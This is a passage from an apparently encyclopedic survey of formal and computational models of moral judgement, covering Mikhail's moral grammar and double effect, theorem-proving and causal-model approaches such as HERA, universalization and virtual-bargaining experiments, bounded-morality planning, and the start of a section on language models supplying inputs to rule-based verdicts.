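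The legal scholar John Mikhail derives both verdicts from rules. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he compares moral judgement to recognising a grammatical sentence, a comparison he takes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's work on language. Speakers can tell whether a sentence they have never heard before is grammatical, using rules they can't state. Mikhail proposes that people judge whether acts are permissible in the same way.

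### Forbidden, permissible, obligatory

Deontic logic can define its main operators from a single one. With F for "forbidden":

permissible(act) = not F(act)

obligatory(act) = F(not doing the act)

If the law forbids a driver to leave an injured cyclist without calling for help, calling for help is obligatory. The first line also guarantees a verdict on every act, because any act that no rule forbids is permissible. Malle pointed out that ordinary respondents don't always treat "permissible" and "not forbidden" as equivalent.

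Duties that arise from breaking other duties cause trouble for simple versions of this logic. A driver ought not to hit anyone, and it ought to be the case that if he hits nobody, he doesn't call an ambulance. If he does hit someone, he ought to call one. Suppose he then hits a cyclist. The first two duties imply that he ought not to call an ambulance, and the third implies that he ought to. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, block such contradictions by attaching each obligation to an agent, a time and a situation, so the duty to call belongs to the situation in which the cyclist has been hit.

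### From a story to a tree

Legal rules apply to acts such as battery and homicide, but a trolley story mentions only trains, switches and men. In Mikhail's account, an observer unconsciously converts the story into a tree of acts. The tree uses an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that people do one thing by doing another. The bystander saves five men by turning the train, and turns the train by throwing a switch. The conversion runs roughly as follows:

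1. Put the acts and events in order of time.
2. Break each one into causes and effects. Throwing a man, for example, involves touching him.
3. Mark the effects as good or bad.
4. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, assume that the agent is aiming at the good effect. That effect is the end, whatever leads to it is a means, and everything else is a side effect.
5. Label any act that meets the definition of a legal wrong.

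For the last step, Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, adapts a definition from American law:

harmful battery = voluntary act + intention to make harmful or offensive contact + harmful contact

These three elements make a case against the agent, but a defence such as consent or self-defence can defeat it. A boxer's knockout meets all three, but his opponent consented to the fight. The rule's result therefore matches the spectators' verdict, whereas the result of Varshney's formula matched it only with a specially chosen k.

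In law, an agent can intend contact that they merely know is practically certain to happen. Turning the train towards a man therefore also counts as battery, but not as *purposeful* battery, which requires the contact to be the agent's end or means. Mikhail's explanation of the trolley cases depends on this distinction.

### Two verdicts, line by line

Three simplified rules are enough for the two cases:

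1. Purposeful battery is forbidden unless the agent has a defence.
2. An act that causes battery or homicide as a side effect is forbidden, unless its good effects outweigh the bad ones and no better option is available.
3. Any act that no rule forbids is permissible.

The first two rules reflect the *principle of double effect*, also called the doctrine of double effect, which originated in Catholic theology. It permits some harms as side effects that it forbids as ends or means.

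| Step | Throwing the switch | Throwing the man |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent do first? | Moves a switch and touches nobody | Grabs and throws a man who hasn't agreed to it |
| What saves the five? | The train turns | The train hits the man and stops |
| Which harms are means? | None | The grabbing, the throwing and the collision, all batteries |
| Which harms are side effects? | The train hits one man, and he dies | The man's death |
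| Does rule 1 forbid the act? | No | Yes |
| Does rule 2 forbid the act? | No, because five lives outweigh one and doing nothing is worse | No need to check |
| Verdict | Permissible | Forbidden |

The man's death is a side effect in both columns, as it is in Mikhail's trees in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017). The agent on the footbridge needs the train to hit the man but doesn't need him to die. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, a similar verdict depended on whether the modeller merged the collision and the death into one variable. Mikhail's rules avoid this problem because the collision is a battery even without the death.

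Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke collected judgements of the two cases from 40 participants in 1998. The difference between the cases gave a chi-square value of 29.0, which would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. If 20 people had judged each case, the value would be 29.0 if 19 permitted the act in one case and 2 in the other. Participants in trolley studies also struggled to explain their judgements. Mikhail reports that one wrote, "I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario."

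The difference is very large, but a much cruder rule against touching bystanders would also predict it. The two rules disagree about the loop case, in which the train has to hit the man on the side track. Double effect forbids turning the train there, while the cruder rule allows it because nobody touches him. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, participants in experiments by Hauser and colleagues found turning the train permissible, although people typically find it less permissible than in the ordinary case, a difference of degree that a simple yes or no can't capture.

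### When a risk is reasonable

Rule 2 requires some way to weigh good effects against bad ones, including effects that may not happen. Mikhail (2011), in *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence*, takes one from the law of negligence, where the jurist Henry Terry had listed five variables in 1915:

- the *magnitude* of the risk, or how likely the conduct is to cause harm
- the value of the *principal object*, which is whatever the conduct puts at risk
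- the value of the *collateral object*, which is whatever the agent hopes to achieve
- the *utility* of the risk, or how likely the conduct is to achieve it
- the *necessity* of the risk, or how likely the agent would be to fail without taking it

In a simple version, a risk is unreasonable when

magnitude × principal object > collateral object × utility × necessity

A driver who glances at his phone to read a message might have a 0.01 chance of hitting a cyclist. If the cyclist's life has a value of 1,000, the left side is 10. The message might have a value of 1, and the glance has a utility of 1 because he is sure to read the message if he looks. He could easily wait, so necessity is only 0.1. The right side is 0.1, and the glance is forbidden. An ambulance driver who speeds might create the same risk to save a patient whose life also has a value of 1,000. With a utility of 0.5 and a necessity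 of 0.4, the right side is 200, so speeding is permissible. If another ambulance has already reached the patient, necessity drops to 0 and speeding is forbidden.

The calculus also covers Knobe's chairman, whose indifference gave him an A of 0 and made his act blameless in the dyadic formula. The calculus forbids his programme unless the profits are worth more than the damage, whatever he intended. But it assigns the footbridge and the switch the same numbers, with one life on the left and five on the right. Only the rule against purposeful battery distinguishes the two cases, because it forbids the throw before the two sides are compared.

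### Proving that an act complies

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the doctrine as conditions that a computer can try to prove. They start from the *event calculus*, a logic in which events can begin or end a state of the world, such as a trolley being on a certain track. They add operators for what agents know, believe, desire, intend and ought to do. For example, I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends φ at time t.

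Ordinary logic can't handle such operators safely. A detective may know that the killer is the owner of the knife without knowing that the killer is Moe, even if Moe owns the knife. In ordinary logic, "Moe" can replace "the owner of the knife" anywhere, which would imply that the detective knows the killer is Moe. Their theorem prover avoids this by temporarily replacing each statement about a mental state with a single symbol, so that no substitution can occur inside it.

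An act complies with the doctrine if:

1. It is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net utility, up to some chosen time, is greater than a threshold.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

A fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, requires harder counterfactual reasoning and was left for future work.

To test whether a harm is a means, the program removes every statement that mentions anyone or anything involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. In this version of the trolley problem, two people are in danger. If the agent switches the trolley to a side track where a man is standing, it would miss the two people even if he weren't there, so his death is a side effect. If the agent instead pushes a man to stop the trolley, his death is a means, because the trolley would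 hit them without him.

The two scenarios needed 39 and 38 formulae. Each simulation took about a second or less, and the proofs took about 1.1 seconds in total. Both acts met the first three conditions, and only the push failed the fourth.

The programmers had to enter the tracks, everyone's position, the utilities and the threshold. They also entered an obligation to save the two people, from which the program derived the agent's intention. The proofs therefore show only that the verdicts follow from the formulae, not that the formulae describe the story correctly or that people would agree with them.

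Condition 3 requires only that the program cannot prove a bad intention, so a malicious agent passes if nobody has entered its malice into the program. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that their method needs access to intentions. They imagine two self-driving cars that have the same utility function and each hit a dog to avoid a person. One has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies.

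The utility function assigns −1 for each dead person at every moment, so an earlier death lowers utility more than a later one. In the paper's layout, the trolley would reach the first person on the main track at moment 4, but a switched trolley would reach the man on the side track at moment 6. If those two were the only people in danger, switching would raise utility by two units, even though one person would die either way, because the death would come two moments later. That gain exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the program would let the agent kill one stranger to save another.

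The test for means can also fail. If the man on the side track had lent the bystander the key to the switch, removing him would remove the key, so the rescue would fail and his death would count as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition far from perfect and note that it becomes unintuitive when the same object appears in both events.

They also discuss the philosopher Frances Kamm's *doctrine of triple effect*, which accommodates the loop case by allowing harm as a means if the agent doesn't intend it. In their program, this would mean dropping condition 4. But the push failed only that condition, so the program would then permit pushing the man too.

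The 2017 program cannot represent uncertainty, and its prover is not guaranteed to reach an answer. *Strength Factors* (2017) proposes a system of uncertainty for the same family of logics. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) sketches an algorithm to automate more of the proofs.

### Checking a causal model

Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel took a simpler approach in HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library. The user writes a *causal agency model*, which lists the possible actions, their consequences, the equations that connect them, the utilities and the agent's intentions. HERA then checks whether a formula is true in that model, which is easier than proving it from general axioms. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), HERA's principles include double effect, consequentialist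 calculations and the Pareto principle from economics. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds Kant's rule against treating people merely as means.

The footbridge needs three equations:

man hit = man thrown

man dies = man hit

five live = man hit

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) sets out HERA's test in Juno, a newer version of the system. Under double effect, a harmful consequence must not cause a good one, and the system identifies causes with the but-for test. Setting "man hit" to 0 makes "five live" 0 as well, so the throw is forbidden if being hit has a negative utility. If the modeller gives a negative utility only to the death, the throw meets this condition, because setting "man dies" to 0 leaves the five alive.

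The but-for test fails when there are two sufficient causes, as in the case of the phone and the brakes. If the agent throws two men off the footbridge and either could have stopped the train, neither collision is a but-for cause of the rescue. Throwing two men then passes the permissibility test that throwing one man fails, unless the modeller has listed the collisions as intended. Halpern and Pearl designed their more elaborate definition of actual causation for such cases, and *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) implements actual causality in a logic programming language.

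*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) praises HERA for allowing several ethical theories, but objects that a person has to build the causal model in advance and that the agent can't revise it when circumstances change. A robot that relied on the footbridge equations would keep returning the same verdict even after learning that the man was too light to stop the train.

Formal rules can also contain mistakes. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, the printed formula for the first condition has an extra "not", so an act that the axioms expressly permit would fail that condition. *Specifying Agent Ethics* explains in words that harm must not cause a *positive* consequence, but its formula also rules out harm that causes a neutral one. The formula would therefore forbid switching the trolley if the man's death had any neutral consequence, such as an entry in the railway's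 log. Readers of the formulae can find such errors, which is an advantage over a verdict with no visible derivation.

### Two earlier systems

MoralDM, which Morteza Dehghani and colleagues built in 2008, took its cases from stories in simplified English, so the programmers had less chance to tailor the symbols to the desired answer. In one story, diverting a convoy of food would save 1,000 people in one refugee camp but cause 100 deaths in another. Human participants tended not to divert it. MoralDM normally compared the numbers, but it reproduced such choices by switching to a second mode when a sacred value was at stake. In that mode, it could treat even a large difference as negligible and select inaction. It also reasoned by analogy with cases it had already decided. Its developers tested it on material from two psychology experiments. It is now mainly of historical interest, partly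 because language models can translate much freer text into symbols.

The mathematical psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre had proposed a literal algebra of morality much earlier, in *An algebraic model of ethical cognition* (1980) and a 1982 book. He gave good the value 1 and evil the value 0, and combined them using the Boolean operations "and" and "or". A lie told to protect a friend combines an evil means with a good end, so it is evil under "and", which gives 0, and good under "or", which gives 1. Lefebvre thought that "and" was the dominant way of combining good and evil in the West, and "or" in the Soviet Union.

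In *Vladimir Lefebvre's Theory of Two Systems of Ethical Cognition*, Umpleby credits the theory with helping the two sides in arms negotiations understand each other. This is weak evidence for the algebra, because a negotiator could use the verbal claim about two moral cultures without any Boolean operations. The theory also assigns a single ethical system to a whole society, even though its members disagree. In the second edition of *Algebra of Conscience*, Lefebvre adds that when both options are morally unacceptable, even the probability of choosing each may vary chaotically. That would make the choice in a trolley problem with two forbidden options impossible to predict, and the theory hard to test on such a problem.

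### Are the rules in the mind?

A set of rules can match people's moral verdicts even if nobody uses those rules to reach them. Martin argues in *Against the Linguistic Analogy* that the comparison between moral judgement and grammar is deeply flawed. Demont objects in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* that Mikhail hasn't shown how the mental processes he describes produce an "ought". A process might label an act as battery without explaining why the observer thinks nobody should do it.

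Part of Mikhail's reply draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem that a mind solves from the steps it takes and the brain tissue that carries them out. Mikhail's rules describe the problem, so they don't have to correspond to particular events in the brain. But Mikhail also thinks that people have unconscious, partly innate knowledge of the rules, and that claim needs separate evidence. His main argument for it is that people make finer distinctions than they were taught or can explain. In 2007, he described the evidence for an innate moral faculty as modest and inconclusive.

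Several theories could account for people's inability to explain a verdict. Haidt took it as a sign that people condemn incest by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards, while Mikhail takes it as a sign that they follow rules they are unaware of.

In 2001, the neuroscientist Joshua Greene and his colleagues found that "personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge, increased activity in brain regions associated with emotion, and concluded that emotion drives the verdicts. Mikhail analysed their dilemmas in legal terms. Of the 25 personal dilemmas, 22 described purposeful battery or homicide, two described rape or sexual battery, and one described a failure to rescue. Only five of the 19 "impersonal" dilemmas involved battery, and the others included fraud, tax evasion and insider trading. In his view, people first recognise a violent crime and then react to it emotionally.

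Mikhail's count shows that the brain scans can't establish that emotion comes first. But it leaves open whether people recognise violence by checking the elements of battery, because a cruder alarm response to physical attacks could pick out most of the same stories. He suggests that humans may share the basic case for battery with other animals, while defences such as consent may be uniquely human. One difficulty for this idea is that three-year-olds often ignore intention, one of the three basic elements.

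### Degrees and exceptions

Rules suit permissibility because people mostly treat it as a yes-or-no matter. They also let someone trace a disputed verdict to a particular fact or rule. But unless a modeller adds probabilities, they can't reproduce the gradual changes in judgement that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found when Hank saved two people instead of five. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's threshold doesn't help, since every act above it gets the same verdict.

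The list of prohibitions also needs a rule about attempts. A gunman who tries to murder a woman but misses without her noticing hasn't committed battery, because he made no contact. He hasn't committed assault in the sense used in American tort law either, because that requires the victim to expect contact. With only these prohibitions, the third rule would make his shot permissible.

Defences make the list much longer. In the legal summary that Mikhail uses, the definition of harmful battery takes up one section, while consent and the use of force in defence of oneself or others take up 28. A program would need all of these, and each contains terms such as "reasonable" that need their own definitions. People also accept exceptions that nobody has written down, such as letting someone with a quick question go to the front of a queue, apparently because everyone waiting could agree to it.

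## Weighing many people's interests

It is hard to describe letting someone with a quick question go to the front of a queue using only one agent and one patient. Ten people might each lose half a minute while the newcomer saves twenty minutes, and nobody is harmed much. A model of this exception to the queue's order has to compare everyone's gains and losses. Several models do this by giving each person a separate utility, but they differ in how they turn these utilities into a verdict.

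### Weights on other people's welfare

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, describe a person's moral outlook as a set of weights on other people's welfare. In slightly simplified notation, the utility of an outcome for someone who cares about others is

utility = (1 − g) × own welfare + g × (v₁ × welfare of person 1 + v₂ × welfare of person 2 + ...)

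Here g runs from 0 for someone completely selfish to 1 for someone completely selfless, the weight on oneself is 1 − g, and each v is the weight on one other person. The v's come from general principles, each of which gives weight to a different set of people: relatives, members of one's own group, people who return favours, members of a wider cooperative community, or everybody. If several principles apply to someone, the weights of those principles are added together, and a personal attachment can add more. The weights on all the principles sum to 1.

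Suppose Nina can give 10 units of welfare to her brother Omar or 20 to Pia, a stranger. Nina's weights are 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on family and 0.2 on everyone. Omar's v is therefore 0.5, because he is both family and a person, while Pia's is 0.2. With g at 0.5, the formula becomes

utility = 0.5 × Nina + 0.25 × Omar + 0.1 × Pia

Helping Omar is worth 2.5 and helping Pia is worth 2, so Nina helps Omar, her brother, although Pia would gain twice as much. Nina would give up 10 units of her own welfare only if Omar gained more than 20 units or Pia more than 50.

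An observer who moves the family weight to "everyone" gives Omar and Pia 0.25 each. Helping Pia is then worth 5, so this observer thinks Nina chose badly. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that some societies condemn favouring relatives as corruption while others see it as a duty. The two observers here agree about who gains what and differ only in their weights, whereas Varshney attributes such disagreements mostly to what people perceive.

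People rarely announce their weights, so a learner has to infer them from choices. The model assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher utility but sometimes don't, and that they make fewer mistakes when the gap is large:

probability of an option ∝ e^(β × utility)

With β at 1, Nina helps Omar with probability 0.62 if she has the family-minded weights and 0.08 if she has the impartial ones. A learner who thought the two equally likely and then saw her help Omar would put the probability that she is family-minded at 0.62/(0.62 + 0.08), or 0.89. The learner could also predict how she would treat a cousin the learner has never met, which would be impossible after learning only how much she values Omar.

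The full model also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so watching a few members helps a learner guess the rest. In a simulated society of 20 people, a learner who mostly saw its own relatives and group quickly worked out their weights but stayed unsure about the other group.

Learners then set their own weights by moving towards the weights of people they value and adjusting their principles to fit their attachments. Someone who gives outsiders no weight but comes to love one of them can remove the inconsistency by giving everybody more weight. In one set of simulations, a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to a randomly chosen person, and impartial principles dominated after three generations. This took about ten generations when people mostly formed attachments within their own group. Without the adjustment for attachments, almost nothing changed.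 These simulations show what follows from the model's assumptions, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not compare them with the history of any real society. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, later drew on the same account for a model that learns from human moral judgements and is meant for autonomous vehicles.

A weighted sum has trouble with fair shares. If Nina puts equal weight on three friends, giving them 10 units each has the same utility as giving one friend 30 and the others nothing. A modeller can fix this by assuming that each extra unit adds less welfare than the last. But this assumption doesn't explain why a friend who did most of the work should get more. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can't represent exchanges based on merit, effort or punishment, because these depend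 on proportion.

### If everyone felt free to do it

Free riding is a problem for any model based only on an act's actual effects. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested people's views of free riding with a story about a lakeside town where 20 holidaymakers fish. A new hook lets its user catch many more fish. The lake is unharmed if fewer than three people use the hook, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook.

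In one version, nobody else is interested in using the hook. In the other, the remaining 19 would all like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows he will be the only user, so he will do no damage. Yet 76% of participants found it acceptable for him to use the hook when nobody else was interested, and only 44% when everybody was.

Levine and colleagues explain the difference by *universalisation*, which means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. They are careful about the wording. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but becoming a dentist isn't wrong, because few people want to be one even though everyone is free to. The relevant number is therefore n, the number of people who would act if they saw nothing wrong with it. The model compares the total utility when nobody acts, U(0), with the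 total when all n do, U(n):

probability of "acceptable" = 1/(1 + e^x)

x = τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + β

Here τ is how much the difference matters, and β is a general leaning towards "unacceptable", unlike the β in Nina's choices. Suppose U(0) is 0, τ is 4 and β is −1, and the total is 0.1 if only John uses the hook and −1 if everyone does. John's act is then acceptable with probability 0.80 when nobody else is interested and 0.05 when everybody is.

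Other models don't predict the drop. John's hook makes no difference to the fish, so his degree of blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is 0. The town has no rule against the hook. A pessimist who expected the 19 others to use their hooks would object to John's only if it might be the one that made the fish population collapse, and 19 hooks would already be enough to do that.

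Participants might still have inferred a social norm from the others' restraint. A further experiment tested this by comparing a lake that had a limit with one that didn't. In both cases, all the others wanted the hook but stuck to traditional methods out of personal commitment, and none of them knew whether the lake had a limit. John's act was acceptable to 51% of participants when the lake had a limit and to 93% when it didn't.

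The dyadic formula gives John's act a wrongness of 0, since H is 0. Counting the fish as victims wouldn't distinguish the two versions, because John catches the same fish in both. The researchers also kept only participants who accepted that nobody else would use the hook. This makes the case a better test of harmless wrongs than the story of the brother and sister, where participants doubted that the sex was harmless. The test is still imperfect, because 14.6% of people in a later group thought that even one hook would make things worse.

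The defender could also let H stand for the harm that would follow if everyone interested used the hook. That would fit the results, but the formula would then need the number of interested people and the lake's limit, which aren't properties of an agent or a patient. Participants also didn't seem to have harm in mind. When Levine and colleagues offered explanations for why it was wrong to use the hook, 86% found "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" convincing, while 25% accepted that it had harmed someone.

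Another version tested whose utility matters. John now runs a tour boat, and a new engine oil would raise his profits and the fishermen's. If too many people use it, the fish die, but John's tours carry on. Some philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant object only to acts that would defeat their own purpose if everyone did them, and John's would not. Yet fewer participants found it acceptable for him to use the oil when the fishermen were interested in using it (42%) than when they weren't (71%), so people seem to consider everyone who depends on the lake.

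### How well the formula fits

The difference between 76% and 44% suggests that roughly a third of participants universalised. In a more detailed experiment, each participant judged John's act with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 and 19 other people interested. Some participants read that the fish would die out once seven people used the hook, and others read that this would happen once thirteen did. Of all participants, 55% always found the act acceptable, 18% never did, and 27% varied in their answers. In this last group, acceptability fell mainly where the number of interested people crossed the limit they had read about.

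Levine and colleagues fitted their equation only to this 27%, using the same τ and β for both limits. They first tried an idealised utility that drops suddenly at the limit, then utilities that a separate group of people had rated. The rated utilities fitted better, with an Akaike information criterion of 609 against 621 (lower is better). But this compares two versions of universalisation, among people selected because their answers varied. The evidence against a norm-based model comes from a separate analysis of the same experiment, in which adding the lake's limit improved the predictions (p = 0.013). Half of the 700 people recruited were excluded for failing control questions, so the percentages describe people who follow such stories closely.

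Children between 4 and 11 judged a similar story, in which Jimmy wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The path will survive unless all the other children who collect stones take one too. In the first version they heard, more children allowed Jimmy to take the stone if he was the only one interested. The effect was small. Of the 180 children who judged both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

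To use the equation, someone must also decide what counts as "the same" act. John's behaviour could fall under "everybody may use the hook" or "everybody named John may use the hook", and the second rule would never endanger a lake. Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose the right description. They also don't claim that people universalise in every case. People can see why punching someone is wrong without imagining everyone doing it.

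### What the parties would agree to

Some exceptions to rules seem to depend on whether the people affected would consent. In *virtual bargaining*, someone works out what the parties would agree to if they could negotiate, and uses that as a guide to what is permissible. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) propose that people use virtual bargaining to decide when they may break a rule.

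*Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews experiments in which a stranger offers someone money to do something to another person's property without permission, such as painting a neighbour's house blue. Suppose the neighbour would want $20,000 to put up with a blue house. If the stranger offers $5,000, no payment from the painter to the neighbour could satisfy both of them. If the stranger offers $1 million, the painter could pay the neighbour $20,000, or even $200,000, and both would be better off.

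Many participants thought it acceptable to take the money, and more did so when the offer was large enough to compensate the neighbour. They were also more willing to break the rule if the neighbour was a reasonable person who would probably agree. The dyadic formula can't easily reproduce the effect of the offer's size, because the painter's intention, the neighbour's vulnerability and the blue paint are the same whatever the stranger offers. A rule that only the owner may alter a house also gives the same answer for every offer. Adding up everyone's welfare does better, but it doesn't explain why participants thought it better for the painter to pay the neighbour than to give the money to charity.

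Similar judgements appear when real rewards are at stake. Le Pargneux and colleagues had people play a lottery in which one player could destroy another's ticket without permission, and doing so released extra tickets. The player could leave the ticket alone, or destroy it and then keep the extra tickets, share them with the ticket's owner, or give tickets of higher value to a third player. Most participants judged sharing with the owner to be morally best.

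The terms people would agree to may not be fair, though. Le Pargneux and Cushman wrote 12 scenarios in which two people both benefit if either does something unpleasant, such as letting a colleague get out of a shared taxi first. They varied how much each person had to lose if the two failed to agree. Across five experiments, participants' moral judgements favoured the person with more bargaining power. A model of negotiation predicts this, since someone with less to lose can hold out for better terms, but many people would hesitate to call it fair.

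Le Pargneux also cautions that the experiments don't show that people imagine offers and counter-offers. People may instead picture an arrangement that suits everyone, such as an even split, and judge the act against it.

### When a rule is good enough

Working out what everyone would accept takes time, and rules are quicker. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, argue that people use both for the same purpose. On their account, the ideal verdict is the one that rational bargainers would reach, and rules are cheap approximations to it. A person should therefore stop relying on a rule when better reasoning is worth the effort:

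think further if (chance that the rule is wrong) × (what a mistake would cost) > cost of thinking

This inequality is a simplified illustration. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer one time in ten and thinking costs the equivalent of $20. If a mistake would cost $100, the expected loss from following the rule is $10, so the rule is good enough. If a mistake would cost $10,000, the expected loss is $1,000, so it makes sense to think.

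Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, found that as the stakes rose in two dilemmas, people relied less on a general rule and more on effortful reasoning. The evidence for language models was mixed. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, built a probabilistic version of the theory for tasks like the blue house. The theory's distinctive prediction is that people switch between the rule and virtual bargaining. According to Le Pargneux's review, about a third of their participants did so, a third always bargained, and a third always followed the rule.

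The effect of higher stakes is also hard to separate from the effect of a better deal. Raising the stranger's offer from $5,000 to $1 million gives the painter a reason to think harder, but it also makes it possible to compensate the neighbour. Even someone who always bargained would become more willing to paint the house. To show that people switch methods, an experiment has to vary the stakes separately from how easily the parties could agree.

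### Breadth and depth

The effort a judgement takes depends on how many people it covers and how far ahead it looks. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, make this the basis of a general theory. They picture the people affected by a decision as points in a network, with links between those who influence each other. *Breadth* is the number of points and links that the decision-maker represents separately, and *depth* is the number of steps ahead that the decision-maker works out. The cost is

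cost = (c₁ × breadth) + (c₂ × breadth × depth^p)

and must stay within a fixed budget. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants and p is at least 1. Since breadth multiplies depth, anyone who represents more people has to look less far ahead.

Their worked example is a social network with five users: two extremists, two moderates, and a connector who links the two pairs. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. A sanction immediately makes a user less polarised and less influential, but it also causes resentment, which fades slowly and increases polarisation later. The score at each moment falls as polarisation and disagreement between linked users rise. Later moments count for less in the total, and a perfect total would be 0.

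| Moments counted | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner that looks only 2 steps ahead sanctions the connector too, because this quickly stops extremism from spreading. It doesn't account for the resentment that later spreads through all the connector's links. In the long run, its choice scores −0.955, while another available choice scores −0.634. Kanwal and colleagues call this loss of about 0.32 *regret*.

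Running the paper's equations one step at a time shows that the choice changes at the seventh moment. Over the first six moments, sanctioning the connector looks better, at −0.46 against −0.50. With the seventh included, it looks worse, at −0.54 against −0.53. The calculation also reveals a small error in the paper, which doesn't affect the choice. The formula for a depth of 2 covers three moments, the start and the two steps after it, but the figures in the table cover only two.

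Too little breadth can cause the same loss. If c₁, c₂ and p are all 1, the cost is breadth × (1 + depth). The full network has five users and six links, so its breadth is 11, and the cost is 33 at a depth of 2 and 121 at a depth of 10. A planner limited to a cost of 33 could still reach a depth of 10 by treating the extremists and the connector as one group and the moderates as another. Two groups and one link have a breadth of only 3. But the theory requires the planner to treat everyone in a group alike, so it can't sanction the extremists without also sanctioning the connector. It therefore loses 0.32 as well, however far ahead it looks.

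A better simplification merges the extremists into one group and the moderates into another but keeps the connector separate. This has a breadth of 5, so planning to a depth of 7 takes 40 units of computation, compared with 88 in the full network, and is enough to make the right choice. However, the theory makes simplifying look too easy because it assumes that a planner who merges people still predicts their behaviour perfectly. Real moderators who grouped users together would make worse predictions.

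### Ethical theories as ways of adding up

Kanwal and colleagues go on to describe ethical theories as strategies for spending a limited budget. Part of each strategy is a rule for combining people's welfare. Three flatmates who have won a prize show how much the rule matters, with invented numbers for how well each would fare:

| Option | Kim | Leo | Mia | Total | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
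| Split the prize equally | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Invest it in Kim's business | 25 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Invest it, and sell Mia's bicycle without asking | 35 | 25 | −15 | 45 | −15 |

In this scheme, a utilitarian maximises the total and so sells the bicycle. A deontologist gives forbidden acts a value of minus infinity, then maximises the total among the rest. If taking someone's property is forbidden, the deontologist chooses the investment without the sale. A contractualist, who bases morality on what people could agree to, maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off and so splits the prize equally. The scheme also treats virtue ethics as learned habits that don't require looking ahead, and care ethics as close attention to a few relationships.

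Kanwal and colleagues call these mappings "deliberately schematic". Their proposal is theoretical, and they don't test it on human judgements. The mapping for contractualism fits poorly with the taxi experiments, where judgements favoured the person with more bargaining power rather than the one who was worse off.

They also suggest that people who share the same values may disagree because they allocate their limited effort differently. The moderation example supports this, because planners with the same goal choose differently when they plan to different depths. The flatmates example fits less well, because all three theories are applied with full knowledge of what each option would bring, and more computing power wouldn't make them agree. Measuring regret doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the theory defines regret relative to a sum of welfare. An equal split therefore counts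 as a loss of 15 compared with selling Mia's bicycle, even for a contractualist with unlimited computing power.

### Malice, merit and a common scale

Models built on utilities explain several judgements that a two-role model can't, but they represent less of the agent's state of mind. Like the classical utilitarian function, they give a careless driver and a malicious one the same score for the same injury. The weights could capture some of the difference. The driver who looks at his phone seems to put little weight on the cyclist's welfare, while the one who aims at her seems to put a negative weight on it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a negative attachment to represent hatred in one simulation, and they suggest subtracting a penalty from the utility of acts that break a rule, including rules about intention. They don't develop either idea into a formula for blame.

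None of the models determines whose utility belongs in the calculation. Levine and colleagues asked about the welfare of the people at the lake, and the fish mattered only because people wanted to catch them. Animals and babies can't bargain, so a model of agreement leaves out their interests unless someone represents them.

Adding utilities also requires a common scale. If Pia's welfare is measured in units half as large, her gain becomes 40, helping her is worth 4 to Nina, and Omar loses his sister's help even though only the units have changed. Virtual bargaining partly avoids this problem, because a deal only requires each person to prefer it to no deal. But a poor neighbour may accept $2,000 to have their house painted blue when a rich one would want $20,000, so under this model a stranger's small offer would justify painting the poor neighbour's house but not the rich one's.

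## Language models as the source of the inputs

The models of the blue house and the fishing lake need numbers, such as how much the stranger offers, how much the neighbour would want, and how many holidaymakers would like to use the hook. In the experiments, the researchers wrote these numbers into their stories or asked participants to estimate them. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can read an ordinary story and supply the numbers instead. If explicit rules compute the judgement from those numbers, the combination is called a *neurosymbolic system*.

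### From a story to a verdict

Take the driver who swerves to frighten a cyclist near a pothole. A system built on Varshney's formula would read and judge the story in four stages:

1. The language model names the parties. The driver is the agent and the cyclist is the patient.
2. The language model rates each feature, for example 0.8 for intentionality, 0.9 for vulnerability and 0.5 for causality.
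3. The formula multiplies the ratings and returns 0.36.
4. The system saves the parties, the ratings and the calculation as a trace.

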